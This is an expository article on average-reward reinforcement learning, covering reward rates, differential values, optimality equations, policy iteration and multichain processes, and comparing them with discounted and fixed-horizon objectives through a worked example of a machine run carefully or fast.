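# Average-reward reinforcement learning and long-run safety requirements

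## Decision processes and three ways to add up reward

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. In average-reward reinforcement learning, the agent tries to maximize its average reward per step over a run that never ends. Most other work uses either the total reward over a limited number of steps or a sum in which later rewards count for less. The choice matters most for systems that run for years without a natural stopping point, such as production lines and packet routers. It also matters for safety, because engineers often write safety requirements as rates, such as a maximum number of failures per hour of operation.

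### The decision process

The standard model is the Markov decision process. At each time step, the process is in some *state* and the agent picks an *action*. The agent then receives a number, the *reward*, and the process moves to its next state, possibly at random. The *transition probability* $p(s' \mid s, a)$ is the probability that the next state is $s'$ when the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$. "Markov" refers to the assumption that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, so the state must include anything from the past that still matters.

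A *policy*, written $\pi$, is a rule that gives the agent an action in each state, or a probability for each available action. A policy is stationary if the rule stays the same over time. With finitely many states and actions, some stationary policy always achieves the best possible average reward, so it is usually enough to consider only stationary policies.

A small example is a machine that an agent can run carefully or fast:

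| State | Action | Reward | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working | Careful | 1 | Working, for certain |
| Working | Fast | 3 | Working or broken, probability 0.5 each |
| Broken | Wait for repair | 0 | Working with probability 0.2, broken with probability 0.8 |

The agent's only decision is how to run a working machine. It therefore has two deterministic policies, "always careful" and "always fast", and a continuum of mixtures between them.

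### Three objectives

The plainest way to score a policy from a starting state $s$ is to add up what it earns over $T$ steps, with $T$ fixed in advance:

$$V_T(\pi, s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} R_t \;\middle|\; S_0 = s, \pi\right]$$

Here $R_t$ is the reward on step $t$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the expected value, the probability-weighted average over all possible outcomes. This is a fixed-horizon objective. It can also represent a probability, because if the only reward is 1, received the first time some event occurs, then $V_T$ is the probability that the event happens within $T$ steps.

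Total reward suits *episodic tasks*, which consist of separate attempts that each start afresh, like games of chess or trips through a maze. An episode lasts until the process reaches a terminal state, so its length may vary, but the total stays finite as long as episodes reliably end. A *continuing task* has no natural end and no resets. The machine's task is episodic if a crew overhauls it every night, with each day as an episode, and continuing if it runs indefinitely through breakdowns and repairs.

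In a continuing task the plain total breaks down. "Always careful" and "always fast" both earn an infinite amount in the end, and two infinite totals give no ranking. One remedy is to shrink later rewards until the sum converges:

$$V_\gamma(\pi, s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \gamma^{\,t-1} R_t \;\middle|\; S_0 = s, \pi\right], \qquad 0 \le \gamma < 1$$

Discounting multiplies a reward received $k$ steps from now by $\gamma^k$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. A steady reward of 1 per step then adds up to $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 10 when $\gamma$ is 0.9.

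Sometimes the problem determines $\gamma$. Dewanto and Gallagher (2021) describe two such situations in *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning*. Money now may be worth more than money later, in which case $(1-\gamma)/\gamma$ acts as an interest rate. Or the process may stop at any step with probability $1-\gamma$ for reasons outside the agent's control, such as somebody switching off a robot, and then the expected total reward until it stops equals the discounted sum. A discount factor of 0.99 corresponds to interest of about 1% per step, or to a mean life of 100 steps. Dewanto and Gallagher add that the second interpretation may be inaccurate when the chance of stopping depends on the state or the action. This is true of the machine, where running fast makes a breakdown likely, so a single $\gamma$ cannot represent the risk of breakdown. Researchers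 disagree about whether to use discounting in a continuing task at all when nothing in the problem determines $\gamma$.

The other remedy is to divide the total by the number of steps and let that number grow:

$$g(\pi, s) = \lim_{T \to \infty} \frac{1}{T}\, V_T(\pi, s)$$

This limit is the *reward rate*, which the mathematical literature calls the gain. Early and late rewards count equally, and no finite stretch of the run affects the limit, however good or bad it is. For a stationary policy in a finite process, the limit always exists, even when the process cycles forever. For example, a process that alternates between a state with reward 2 and a state with reward 0 has a reward rate of 1, although the reward per step never converges.

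### Where a policy spends its time

Once the policy is fixed, the decision process becomes a Markov chain, which moves between states with fixed probabilities. The chain's long-run behaviour depends on which states it keeps returning to.

A state is *recurrent* if the chain, starting there, returns with probability 1, and it then returns infinitely often. A state is *transient* if the probability of return is below 1, in which case the visits eventually stop. An *absorbing* state is one that the chain never leaves. Recurrent states form closed groups. The chain can get from any state in a group to any other but cannot leave the group, and every finite chain has at least one such group. Under "always fast", both states of the machine are recurrent and form a single group. Under "always careful", the working state is absorbing and the broken state is transient, because a machine that starts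 broken is repaired once and never breaks again.

The *stationary distribution* is the long-run share of time that a policy spends in each state. Writing $d(s)$ for the share of state $s$, and $p_\pi$ for the transition probabilities under the policy, it satisfies

$$d(s') = \sum_{s} d(s)\, p_\pi(s' \mid s), \qquad \sum_s d(s) = 1$$

In words, the flow into each state balances the flow out of it. For the machine under "always fast", the flow from working to broken is 0.5 times the working share, and the flow back is 0.2 times the broken share:

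$$0.5\, d(\text{working}) = 0.2\, d(\text{broken}), \qquad d(\text{working}) + d(\text{broken}) = 1$$

The solution is 2/7 working and 5/7 broken. The average lengths of the spells give the same answer. A spell of work lasts 2 steps on average, because each step ends it with probability 0.5, and a spell of repair lasts 5. An average cycle therefore has 7 steps, 2 of them working.

The starting state soon stops mattering here. If the machine starts out working, the probability that it is working after one step is 0.5, and after five steps it is 0.2874. If it starts out broken, these probabilities are 0.2 and 0.2850. Each step multiplies the gap between the two cases by 0.3, and both probabilities approach 2/7, or about 0.2857.

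### When the starting state matters

Not every process behaves like this. Researchers classify decision processes by what their policies can do, and much of average-reward reinforcement learning depends on which class a problem belongs to.

| Class | Condition | Example | Reward rate of a given policy | Best achievable reward rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unichain | Every policy has a single recurrent group, plus possibly some transient states | The machine | Same from every start | Same from every start |
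| Communicating | For any two states, some policy leads from one to the other | A robot that can stay in either of two rooms or cross between them | May depend on the start | Same from every start |
| Weakly communicating | A closed communicating part, plus states that are transient under every policy | The same robot, delivered by a lift that it cannot re-enter | May depend on the start | Same from every start |
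| Multichain, and not weakly communicating | Some policy has two or more recurrent groups, and no policy can connect them all | The machine, if nobody can repair it | May depend on the start | May depend on the start |

In a unichain process, the chain reaches the single recurrent group from any starting state in a finite expected number of steps. The expected total reward before that point is bounded, so its contribution to the average over $T$ steps goes to zero as $T$ grows. The same stationary distribution then determines the long-run average reward for every starting state.

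The classes overlap: the machine is both communicating and unichain, since running fast leads from working to broken and a repair leads back. The robot's process is communicating but not unichain, because the policy "always stay" has two recurrent groups, one in each room, and receives the current room's reward at every step. The *best* rate is still the same from both rooms, because a robot in the lower-reward room can cross to the other one, and the finite reward it loses through the delay doesn't change the long-run average.

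Zurek and Chen (2026), in *Bellman Residual Bracketing*, define the diameter of a decision process as the longest average travel time from one state to another, using the fastest policy for each ordered pair of states. A process is communicating exactly when its diameter is finite. The machine's diameter is 5, because running fast takes 2 steps on average to break it and a repair takes 5.

A small change can move a problem into another class. *Steady-State Planning in Expected Reward Multichain MDPs* (2020) gives a three-state unichain process that stops being unichain when one state gains a self-loop, an action that leaves the process where it is. *Deterministic MDPs with Adversarial Rewards and Bandit Feedback* (2012) shows that joining two separate unichain processes with one action in each direction produces a process that is weakly communicating but generally not unichain. Many real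 systems include an option to stay put, so the unichain condition is much stronger than it looks.

"Multichain" is sometimes used strictly, for a process in which at least one policy has more than one recurrent group, as with the robot's two rooms, and sometimes loosely, for any decision process. *Learning Weakly Communicating Average-Reward CMDPs* (2026) uses the loose sense when it treats unichain processes as a subset of weakly communicating ones, and weakly communicating processes as a subset of multichain ones.

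In the last row of the table, even the best reward rate can depend on the starting state. Wan, Naik and Sutton (2020), in *Learning and Planning in Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes*, give the simplest case, in which no policy passes between two sets of states, so they amount to two unrelated problems. They write that a learning algorithm would just optimise whichever problem it found itself in, but that an optimal policy is hard to define formally. They therefore assume a communicating process, as much of the literature does.

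That reasoning applies when neither half can be reached from the other, but it fits poorly when the agent can move from one to the other and not back. If the probability of repair is 0, the machine has two absorbing states under "always careful", and the policy earns 1 per step forever from a working start and 0 per step from a broken one. The agent can also move itself from the good half to the bad one, because a single fast step breaks the machine with probability 0.5. In such a process, if a run has a 0.9 chance of ending up in a group of states that gives a reward of 1 per step and a 0.1 chance of ending up in one that gives none, the expected reward rate from the start is 0.9, although no single run averages 0.9 in the long term.

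### From catalogue mailings to continuing tasks

The operations researcher Ronald Howard introduced the reward rate to the field in his 1960 book *Dynamic Programming and Markov Processes*. Howard (2002) recalls that the work was motivated by a commercial problem, secret at the time, of which catalogues the retailer Sears, Roebuck should mail. The model had about 50 states and one transition per season, and its reward was the marginal profit minus the cost of the catalogues. Howard solved it for both discounted and average reward. The best policy gave up some immediate return for better future states, and the model predicted a rise in profitability of a few percent, worth several million dollars a year. Because the computation was slow, Howard looked for a more direct method and developed policy iteration, which is still a standard algorithm.

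In *Research in Semi-Markovian Decision Structures* (1964), Howard later extended the theory to processes whose steps take varying amounts of time. The paper defines the gain as the average reward per unit time in the steady state, and it assumes a single recurrent group so that the gain does not depend on the starting state. Its examples, from operations research, are machines that earn while they run and incur a charge when they break down, and a stockroom where minimising the average cost per unit time gives the classic formula for order size.

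Howard's methods need the transition probabilities in advance. More than thirty years later, Schwartz (1993), in *A Reinforcement Learning Method for Maximizing Undiscounted Rewards*, introduced R-learning, which learns by trial and error to maximize the reward rate and is modelled on Q-learning, a popular discounted algorithm. The paper disputes that discounting is necessary. A companion paper, *Thinking Locally to Act Globally* (Schwartz, 1993), illustrates the objection with a toy world in which one action brings an immediate reward of 1000 but poor prospects afterwards. Discounting favours that action whenever the discount factor is below about 0.998. Schwartz assumed that a policy's reward rate does not depend on the starting state, but conceded that this might not hold in practice.

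Sridhar Mahadevan compared discounted and average-reward versions of Q-learning experimentally in 1994 and published a survey of average-reward methods in 1996. A second paper by Mahadevan that year examined finer criteria that can separate policies with equal reward rates. Differential values, which measure how much better one state is than another, are usually used for this purpose.

For a long time, few researchers studied the average-reward approach. Wan and colleagues called it "arguably the most important" formulation for reinforcement learning, and noted that it had received much less attention than the episodic and discounted ones. It is now used mainly for continuing tasks. *A Harmonic Mean Formulation of Average Reward Reinforcement Learning in SMDPs* (2026) recommends it especially where a good policy revisits the same states repeatedly. *Learning Without Time-Based Embodiment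 Resets in Soft-Actor Critic* (2025) trains simulated robots without the usual timed resets, using a method similar to earlier ones that subtract an estimate of the average reward.

Some researchers use discounted algorithms but evaluate them by reward rate. *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks* (2025) does this with well-known discounted methods, on the grounds that the field understands them better.

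*Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a monograph mostly about discounted and fixed-horizon problems, describes many basic statistical questions about average reward as open. Zurek and Chen have since answered one of them by determining, up to constant factors, how many sampled transitions a learner needs to find a nearly optimal policy when it can sample from any state and action. The old assumption about starting states persists. *Ergodic Risk Measures* (2025) adopts average reward as a natural fit for agents that never stop learning, and describes it as commonplace to assume conditions under which the reward rate is the same wherever the agent starts.

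## The reward rate and differential values

The reward rate is one number for a whole policy, so it doesn't show which action to take in a given state. Under "always fast", for example, the machine works 2/7 of the time and earns 3 per step while it works, so its reward rate is 6/7 from either starting state. To choose an action, an agent needs to know how much better off it is in one state than in another. It can't use the total future reward to compare them, because that total is infinite.

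The expected total therefore has the same long-run slope from both states, and subtracting 6/7 from the reward at every step removes the growth and leaves a finite sum:

| Under "always fast" | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Sum over all steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected reward, starting working | 3 | 1.5 | 1.05 | 0.915 | Infinite |
| The same, minus 6/7 | 2.143 | 0.643 | 0.193 | 0.058 | 3.061 |
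| Expected reward, starting broken | 0 | 0.6 | 0.78 | 0.834 | Infinite |
| The same, minus 6/7 | −0.857 | −0.257 | −0.077 | −0.023 | −1.224 |

The adjusted rewards shrink by a factor of 0.3 per step, which is the factor by which the effect of the starting state fades. Their sum is the *differential value* of the starting state, also called the bias:

$$h_\pi(s) = \lim_{T \to \infty} \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \left(R_t - g_\pi\right) \;\middle|\; S_0 = s, \pi\right]$$

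Here $g_\pi$ is the policy's reward rate, which for now is the same from every state. The differential value measures how much more total reward a state yields than the reward rate alone would predict. The survey *Average-reward model-free reinforcement learning* (Dewanto, Dunn and colleagues, 2020) also describes it as the difference in expected total reward between a run that starts in $s$ and a run whose starting state is drawn from the stationary distribution. The survey also interprets it as a kind of transient reward, because the terms that contribute to it come from before the chain settles into that distribution.

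### The evaluation equation

Nobody has to add up an infinite series to find these values. The first step from state $s$ contributes the expected reward $r_\pi(s)$ minus the reward rate. The process is then in some state $s'$, and everything still to come adds up to the differential value of $s'$. Therefore

$$h_\pi(s) = r_\pi(s) - g_\pi + \sum_{s'} p_\pi(s' \mid s)\, h_\pi(s')$$

In words, the value of a state is the reward, minus the rate, plus the expected value of the next state. For the machine under "always fast", the two equations are

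$$h(\text{working}) = 3 - g + 0.5\,h(\text{working}) + 0.5\,h(\text{broken})$$

$$h(\text{broken}) = 0 - g + 0.2\,h(\text{working}) + 0.8\,h(\text{broken})$$

Let $\Delta$ be the gap $h(\text{working}) - h(\text{broken})$. The first equation is then $0.5\Delta = 3 - g$ and the second is $0.2\Delta = g$. Adding them gives $0.7\Delta = 3$, so the gap is 30/7, or about 4.29, and the rate is 6/7. Under "always careful" the first equation is $0 = 1 - g$, so the rate is 1 and the gap is 5. In both cases the gap is five times the rate, because a repair takes 5 steps on average and the machine earns nothing during that time.

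The equations determine the gap between the two values but not the values themselves. Adding the same constant to every value changes both sides of each equation equally, so the shifted values are also a solution. There are too few equations to determine every unknown, because there is one equation per state, but the unknowns are one value per state plus the rate. In a unichain process, solutions differ only by such a constant.

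One way to fix the constant is to set the value of a reference state to 0. Wan and colleagues point out that the definition above instead makes a policy's differential values *centred*, meaning that their average, weighted by the share of time spent in each state, is zero. The table's values are centred, since 2/7 of 3.061 and 5/7 of −1.224 cancel. Earlier learning algorithms converged to values shifted from the centred ones by a constant. The shift doesn't affect which actions an agent chooses, because the choice depends only on differences in value between states.

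### Processes that never settle

The limit in the definition can fail to exist when a chain cycles forever. The earlier process, which alternates between rewards of 2 and 0, has a reward rate of 1. Starting from the state with reward 2, the adjusted rewards are 1, −1, 1, −1 and so on, so their running total alternates between 1 and 0 and never converges.

The standard remedy is to average the running totals as well. *Faster Fixed-Point Methods for Multichain MDPs* (Zurek and Chen, 2025) defines the differential value this way, using a Cesàro limit, which is the limit of the average of the first $n$ terms of a sequence. The running totals 1, 0, 1, 0 average to 1/2, so the state with reward 2 has a differential value of 1/2, and the same calculation gives −1/2 for the other state. These values satisfy the evaluation equation, since $1/2 = 2 - 1 - 1/2$. The stationary distribution of a periodic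 chain also requires averaging, because the probability of being in a given state keeps oscillating while the share of time spent there converges. When the chain is aperiodic, the ordinary limits exist and the extra averaging doesn't change them.

### Total reward over a finite number of steps

The evaluation equation also gives an exact formula for the expected total reward over any number of steps. Rearranged, it expresses the expected reward in each state as the rate plus an expected drop in differential value:

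$$r_\pi(S_t) = g_\pi + h_\pi(S_t) - \mathbb{E}\left[h_\pi(S_{t+1}) \mid S_t\right]$$

Add this up from $t = 0$ to $t = T-1$ and take expectations. The value of $S_1$ appears once with a minus sign and once with a plus sign, and so does every later value except the last. The sum telescopes to

$$V_T(\pi, s) = g_\pi T + h_\pi(s) - \mathbb{E}\left[h_\pi(S_T) \mid S_0 = s, \pi\right]$$

The expected total reward over $T$ steps is the rate times $T$, plus the differential value of the starting state, minus the expected differential value of the state at step $T$. This holds for periodic chains too, and any constant added to the values cancels out. In an aperiodic chain with centred values, the last term goes to zero. Dewanto and colleagues describe the expected total reward in this case as approaching a straight line, with the rate as its slope and the starting state's differential value as its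 intercept.

Under "always fast", the line for a machine that starts out working is $6T/7 + 3.061$. After 10 steps the expected total is 11.63, compared with 10 for "always careful". The careful policy's line is steeper but has a lower intercept, and its total first exceeds the fast policy's at step 22.

The last two terms in the formula can differ by at most the *span*, which is the largest differential value minus the smallest:

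$$\left|V_T(\pi, s) - g_\pi T\right| \le \mathrm{span}(h_\pi) = \max_{s'} h_\pi(s') - \min_{s'} h_\pi(s')$$

So the expected average reward over $T$ steps lies within $\mathrm{span}(h_\pi)/T$ of the reward rate. The span under "always careful" is 5. If the machine starts broken, it earns an expected 5.54 in the first 10 steps, which is 4.46 less than it would earn at the reward rate, and the shortfall approaches 5 but never exceeds it. After 500 steps, the expected average lies within 0.01 of the rate from any starting state. These results apply to expected totals. In a single run of "always fast", the total also varies at random, by an amount that typically grows with the square root of $T$.

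### The optimality equation

To find the best policy, replace the policy's action in the evaluation equation with the best available one:

$$g^* + h(s) = \max_a \left[\, r(s,a) + \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s, a)\, h(s') \right]$$

This is the average-reward optimality equation for processes in which the best rate $g^*$ is the same from every state. Any policy that picks a maximising action in each state achieves $g^*$.

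The telescoping argument proves both claims. For any action in state $s$, the reward plus the expected next value is at most $g^* + h(s)$. Summing these inequalities over $T$ steps shows that no policy, even one that changes over time, can earn an expected total of more than $g^* T + \mathrm{span}(h)$. Its long-run average per step therefore cannot exceed $g^*$. If every action is maximising, the inequalities become equalities and the average converges to $g^*$.

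For the machine, the solution is a reward rate of 1 and a gap of 5 between the values of the two states, so we can give the working state a value of 0 and the broken state a value of −5. Running carefully then scores $1 + 0 = 1$, while running fast scores $3 + 0.5 \times 0 + 0.5 \times (-5) = 0.5$. A single fast step followed by careful running therefore loses 0.5 compared with running carefully throughout. The extra reward of 2 does not make up for a 0.5 chance of losing 5, so "always careful" is optimal. By the bound above, no way of running the machine can earn an expected total of more than $T + 5$ in $T$ steps.

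If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the span of an optimal solution is at most the diameter, the longest average travel time between two states, as Zurek and Chen note in *Bellman Residual Bracketing*. This is because an agent in the worst state can travel to the best one, giving up at most the difference between $g^*$ and the lowest possible reward on each step. For the machine, that difference is 1 and the diameter is 5, so the span equals the bound of 5.

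Yu and Heidt (2026) point out in *Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning for Multichain MDPs* that solutions to the optimality equation can differ by more than a constant, even in a communicating process. Suppose the robot with two rooms earns 1 for staying in either room and 0 for crossing. The best rate is 1, and the equation only requires the difference between the rooms' values to be from −1 to 1, although their differential values under "always stay" are equal. When optimal policies settle in different parts of the process, the equation only loosely constrains the values of those parts relative to one another.

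### Howard's policy iteration

The maximum makes the optimality equation nonlinear, so solving it directly is harder than evaluating one policy. Howard's policy iteration solves it as a series of evaluations. In a unichain process it works as follows:

1. Start with any deterministic policy.
2. Solve the evaluation equations for the policy's rate and differential values, with the value of one reference state set to 0.
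3. In each state, find the action with the highest reward plus expected next value. Keep the current action if it is among the best.
4. If no action has changed, stop. Otherwise return to step 2 with the new policy.

For the initial policy, "always fast", step 2 gives a rate of 6/7 and a gap of 30/7. With the working state's value set to 0, running fast scores $3 - 15/7 = 6/7$ and running carefully scores 1, so the agent switches to careful. The next evaluation gives a rate of 1 and a gap of 5. Running fast now scores 0.5 against 1 for careful, so the agent keeps the careful policy and the algorithm stops after two evaluations.

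A short calculation shows why the rate never falls. Let $A(s)$ be the amount by which the new policy's action in state $s$ outscores the old one under the old policy's values. Averaging the old values over the new policy's stationary distribution $d'$ makes them cancel, and what remains is

$$g_{\text{new}} - g_{\text{old}} = \sum_s d'(s)\, A(s)$$

Step 3 ensures that $A(s)$ is never negative. In the switch from fast to careful, $A$ is 1/7 in the working state, where the new policy spends all its time, so the rate rises by 1/7. The formula also holds for changes that make the policy worse. In the switch from careful to fast, $A$ is $-0.5$ in the working state, where the fast policy spends 2/7 of its time, so the rate falls by 1/7. If the only improvements are in transient states, the rate stays the same and the differential values rise. The algorithm never repeats a policy, and since there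 are finitely many deterministic policies, it must stop.

Policy iteration may take a very long time to find an optimal policy. In *Policy Iteration Is Not Polynomial for Deterministic Markov Decision Processes*, Zhong and Ye (2026) constructed deterministic processes, with at most four actions per state, on which the number of rounds grows exponentially with the number of states. The algorithm in effect counts in binary. Each policy contains a cycle that encodes a number, and every three rounds the algorithm moves to a cycle with a slightly higher average reward, even though a much better cycle is available all along. With 880 states, the reward rate from every state is still less than half the best possible after more than six million rounds. This disproved a conjecture that, in processes like these, the number of rounds never exceeds the number of state-action pairs.

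Howard's method updates every state at once, so each state's choice relies on values that the other updates will make out of date. Zhong and Ye also analysed a version that changes only the state with the largest improvement before evaluating again. For deterministic processes with $N$ states and $M$ state-action pairs, this version needs at most on the order of $N^3 M^2 \log^2(2N)$ rounds. The bad cases for Howard's method also depend on very finely graded rewards. If the rewards are whole numbers between zero and a limit that grows only polynomially with the number of states, Howard's method also finishes in a polynomial number of rounds on deterministic average-reward problems.

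### When the best rate depends on the state

In a multichain process, a single number $g^*$ may not be enough, and the optimality equation becomes a nested pair:

$$g^*(s) = \max_a \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s, a)\, g^*(s')$$

$$g^*(s) + h(s) = \max_{a \in A^*(s)} \left[\, r(s,a) + \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s, a)\, h(s') \right]$$

Here $A^*(s)$ is the set of actions that attain the maximum in the first equation. Zurek and Chen describe the pair as two subproblems: navigation, which means steering toward the region with the best long-run reward, and performing well within that region. Immediate rewards don't appear in the first equation, so it rules out any action that lowers the best rate the agent can expect from then on, however large the action's immediate reward. When $g^*$ is the same in every state, every action satisfies the first equation and the second is the ordinary optimality equation.

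If nobody can repair the machine, the best rate is 1 from the working state and 0 from the broken one. In the first equation, running carefully keeps the expected future rate at 1, while running fast halves it to 0.5. So $A^*(\text{working})$ contains only careful running, and the second equation then gives a rate of 1.

The restriction to $A^*(s)$ is awkward to compute with, but Zurek and Chen warn that if both equations range over all actions instead, a solution may have the wrong rate. For the irreparable machine, one such solution has differential values of 0 in both states and rates of 3 for working and 0 for broken. Running carefully attains the maximum in the first equation, because the machine stays in the state with rate 3, and running fast attains the maximum in the second, because it earns 3. But no policy earns 3 per step forever, and the true best rate is 1. The solution is wrong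 because it combines the reward of running fast with the durability of running carefully. A solution is guaranteed to have the right rate if a single policy attains both maxima.

Zurek and Chen bound the reward rate a policy loses through bad navigation. This part of its shortfall is at most the expected number of times it takes an action that lowers the best attainable rate, multiplied by the largest such drop. The rest comes from errors in the second equation. On the irreparable machine, "always fast" takes an average of 2 rate-lowering actions before the breakdown, and each lowers the best attainable rate by 0.5 in expectation. The product is 1, which equals the policy's actual loss because its rate is 0 instead of 1.

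Policy iteration follows the same order. In Zhong and Ye's one-state-at-a-time version, the algorithm first makes changes that lead to a state with a higher rate, and it compares differential values only when no such changes are left. *Vector Bellman Theory for Multichain Robust Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes* (2026) applies the same rule to two-player problems. Yu and Heidt handle the navigation problem by dividing the states into communicating groups and transient states. They solve the ordinary optimality equation inside each group, then decide for each group whether the agent should stay or leave.

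### Policies with equal rates

Two policies with the same reward rate can have very different early results. Suppose the agent runs the repairable machine fast for the first million steps and carefully from then on. Its reward rate is exactly 1, the same as if it had been careful from the start. But the machine breaks down about 143,000 times during the first million steps. The agent loses 0.5 on each of about 286,000 fast steps, so its expected total stays about 143,000 lower than if it had always been careful. The loss grows without limit as the fast period gets longer.

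Policies that never change their rule can differ in the same way. Yu and Heidt give an example in which the agent must pass through a particular state to reach a region that gives a reward of 1 per step forever. It can take a direct route with a penalty of $K$, where $K$ is any positive number, or a route that is one step longer and earns 2. Both policies have a reward rate of 1. The longer route collects $K + 2$ more on the way but loses 1 by arriving a step later, so its total reward remains $K + 1$ higher permanently. An algorithm that optimises only the rate does not distinguish between the routes, and one that minimises the number of steps to the region will choose the route with the penalty.

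In an episodic task, the reward rate can't distinguish between policies that reliably finish. There is no reward after the task ends, so all of these policies have a rate of 0. Good and bad policies differ only in their differential values, and the differential value of the starting state is the expected total reward before the task ends.

*Bias optimality* uses differential values to break ties between policies with the best reward rate. Among these policies, a bias-optimal one has the highest differential value in every state. The comparison requires the values exactly as defined. Shifting each policy's values so that some reference state has value 0 makes the policies appear to tie in that state, even when one of them earns more from it.

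In Yu and Heidt's simplest example, an agent in state $x$ can stay there forever and earn nothing, or move to an absorbing state $z$, earning 1 on the way and nothing afterwards. Both choices have a reward rate of 0. The differential value of $x$ is 0 if the agent stays and 1 if it leaves, so leaving is bias-optimal. If the reward for moving is $-1$ instead, staying is bias-optimal.

Finding a bias-optimal policy takes one more round of optimisation. Let $h^*$ be the best achievable differential values. If a policy uses only actions that attain the maxima in the optimality equations, then by the $T$-step formula its differential values equal $h^*$ minus the long-run average of $h^*$ along its run. The best such policy therefore minimises that average, which is another average-reward problem, with reward $-h^*$. In the example, $h^*$ is 1 at $x$ and 0 at $z$. Staying at $x$ keeps the average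 at 1, so the policy's differential value at $x$ is 0, while leaving lowers the average to 0 and keeps that value at 1. One of Yu and Heidt's algorithms likewise approximates $h^*$ and then solves a second average-reward problem built from it. In their experiments, it consistently earned more in the early part of a run than their basic algorithm, which optimises only the rate.

Bias optimality can also leave ties. Earning 1 on the first step and 0 on the second gives the same differential value as earning them in the opposite order. An agent that prefers the earlier reward needs a finer criterion. Expanding the discounted value as the discount factor approaches 1 gives a series of such criteria.

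## What changes under discounting or a fixed horizon

By reward rate, careful running beats fast running on the machine, at 1 per step against 6/7. A discount factor or a deadline can reverse this ranking. For a machine that starts out working, the three objectives give these results:

| Objective | Always careful | Always fast | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discounted, factor 0.9 | 10 | 11.51 | Always fast |
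| Discounted, factor 0.99 | 100 | 88.76 | Always careful |
| Total over 10 steps | 10 | 11.63 | Careful for 7 steps, then fast for 3 (earns 12.55) |
| Total over 100 steps | 100 | 88.78 | Careful for 97 steps, then fast for 3 (earns 102.55) |
| Reward rate | 1 | 0.857 | Always careful |

### Where discounting reverses the ranking

Suppose the agent normally runs the machine carefully and considers a single fast step. That step earns 2 more than a careful one, but with probability 0.5 the machine is broken on the next step. A broken machine forgoes a reward of 1 per step. It is still under repair $k$ steps after the breakdown with probability $0.8^k$, and discounting multiplies the loss on that step by $\gamma^k$. Valued on the first broken step, a breakdown therefore costs

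$$\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} (0.8\gamma)^k = \frac{1}{1 - 0.8\gamma}$$

From the point of view of the fast step, this loss lies one step ahead and has a probability of 0.5. The fast step pays off when

$$2 > \frac{0.5\,\gamma}{1 - 0.8\gamma}, \qquad \text{that is, when} \quad \gamma < \frac{20}{21} \approx 0.952$$

The machine involves only one decision, so this comparison determines the whole policy. "Always fast" is optimal below 20/21, "always careful" is optimal above it, and the two tie at 20/21.

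Without discounting, the loss from a breakdown is 5, the difference between the differential values of the two states. A discount factor of 0.9 reduces this loss to 3.57 because the later steps of the repair count for less. The expected loss from a fast step is then 1.61, which is smaller than the gain of 2. With a factor of 0.99, the expected loss is 2.38, so careful running is better.

### The end effect

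With a fixed horizon, the best action can depend on how many steps remain. Let $W_n$ and $B_n$ be the best expected totals from a working and a broken machine with $n$ steps left. Both are 0 when $n = 0$, and the rest follow by working backwards:

$$W_n = \max\left\{\,1 + W_{n-1},\;\; 3 + 0.5\,W_{n-1} + 0.5\,B_{n-1}\right\}, \qquad B_n = 0.2\,W_{n-1} + 0.8\,B_{n-1}$$

| Steps left | Total if careful now | Total if fast now | Better action | $W_n - B_n$ |
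|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | Fast | 3 |
| 2 | 4 | 4.5 | Fast | 3.9 |
| 3 | 5.5 | 5.55 | Fast | 4.17 |
| 4 | 6.55 | 6.465 | Careful | 4.336 |
| 5 | 7.55 | 7.382 | Careful | 4.469 |

Fast running is better when half the gap $W_{n-1} - B_{n-1}$ is less than 2, which means the gap is below 4. The gap passes 4 when three steps remain. Each extra step beyond that multiplies the gap by 0.8 and adds 1, so it rises towards 5 and stays above 4. The best policy for any longer horizon is therefore careful running until three steps remain and fast running after that.

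This change of behaviour near the deadline is an end effect. A breakdown reduces the reward only a little when few steps remain, because the objective doesn't count anything after the last step. A machine that is working when the three fast steps begin has a 0.695 probability of being broken at the deadline. Running it fast is sensible if the owner plans to scrap it that day. Dewanto and Gallagher give an example from basketball, where a shot from beyond half court is a good choice only in the final seconds.

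The end effect is harmful when the deadline exists only for planning. Suppose an operator optimises each block of ten steps separately. Every block ends with three fast steps, and the next block often starts with a broken machine. The long-run reward rate is about 0.918, although each plan is optimal for its block.

Another common approach is to plan a fixed number of steps ahead, carry out only the first step, and then plan again. An agent that looks three or fewer steps ahead runs the machine fast forever, while one that looks four or more steps ahead runs it carefully forever. The second agent's plans end with fast steps, but it never carries them out.

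A moving horizon can also make an agent put off a reward forever. *General Discounting versus Average Reward* (Hutter, 2006) describes an agent that can collect a reward once, at any step $k$, and receives $(k-1)/k$ when it does. If the agent always looks two steps ahead, waiting one more step always looks better than collecting now, so it never collects. With a fixed deadline it collects on the last step, but it waits forever in the limit as the deadline goes to infinity. Discounting prevents this. With a discount factor of 0.9, for example, the best time to collect is step 4, and the agent keeps to that plan as time passes.

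### Expanding the discounted value

The discounted value contains both the reward rate and the differential value. Substituting the evaluation equation into the discounted sum gives, for a policy with the same rate from every state,

$$V_\gamma(\pi, s) = \frac{g_\pi}{1-\gamma} + h_\pi(s) - (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \gamma^{\,t-1}\, \mathbb{E}\left[h_\pi(S_t) \mid S_0 = s\right]$$

The weights $(1-\gamma)\gamma^{t-1}$ add up to 1, so the last term is a weighted average of the differential values along the run. As $\gamma$ approaches 1, the weights spread over more and more steps, and the average approaches the one under the stationary distribution. For centred values that average is 0. Hence

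$$V_\gamma(\pi, s) = \frac{g_\pi}{1-\gamma} + h_\pi(s) + e_\gamma(s), \qquad e_\gamma(s) \to 0 \text{ as } \gamma \to 1$$

This expansion goes back to a 1962 paper by the statistician David Blackwell. It is close to the formula for the total over $T$ steps, with $1/(1-\gamma)$ in place of $T$. For "always fast" from a working start with a discount factor of 0.9, the three terms are 8.571, 3.061 and −0.126, which add up to 11.507. With a factor of 0.99, the first term rises to 85.714 and the third, the error, shrinks to −0.013.

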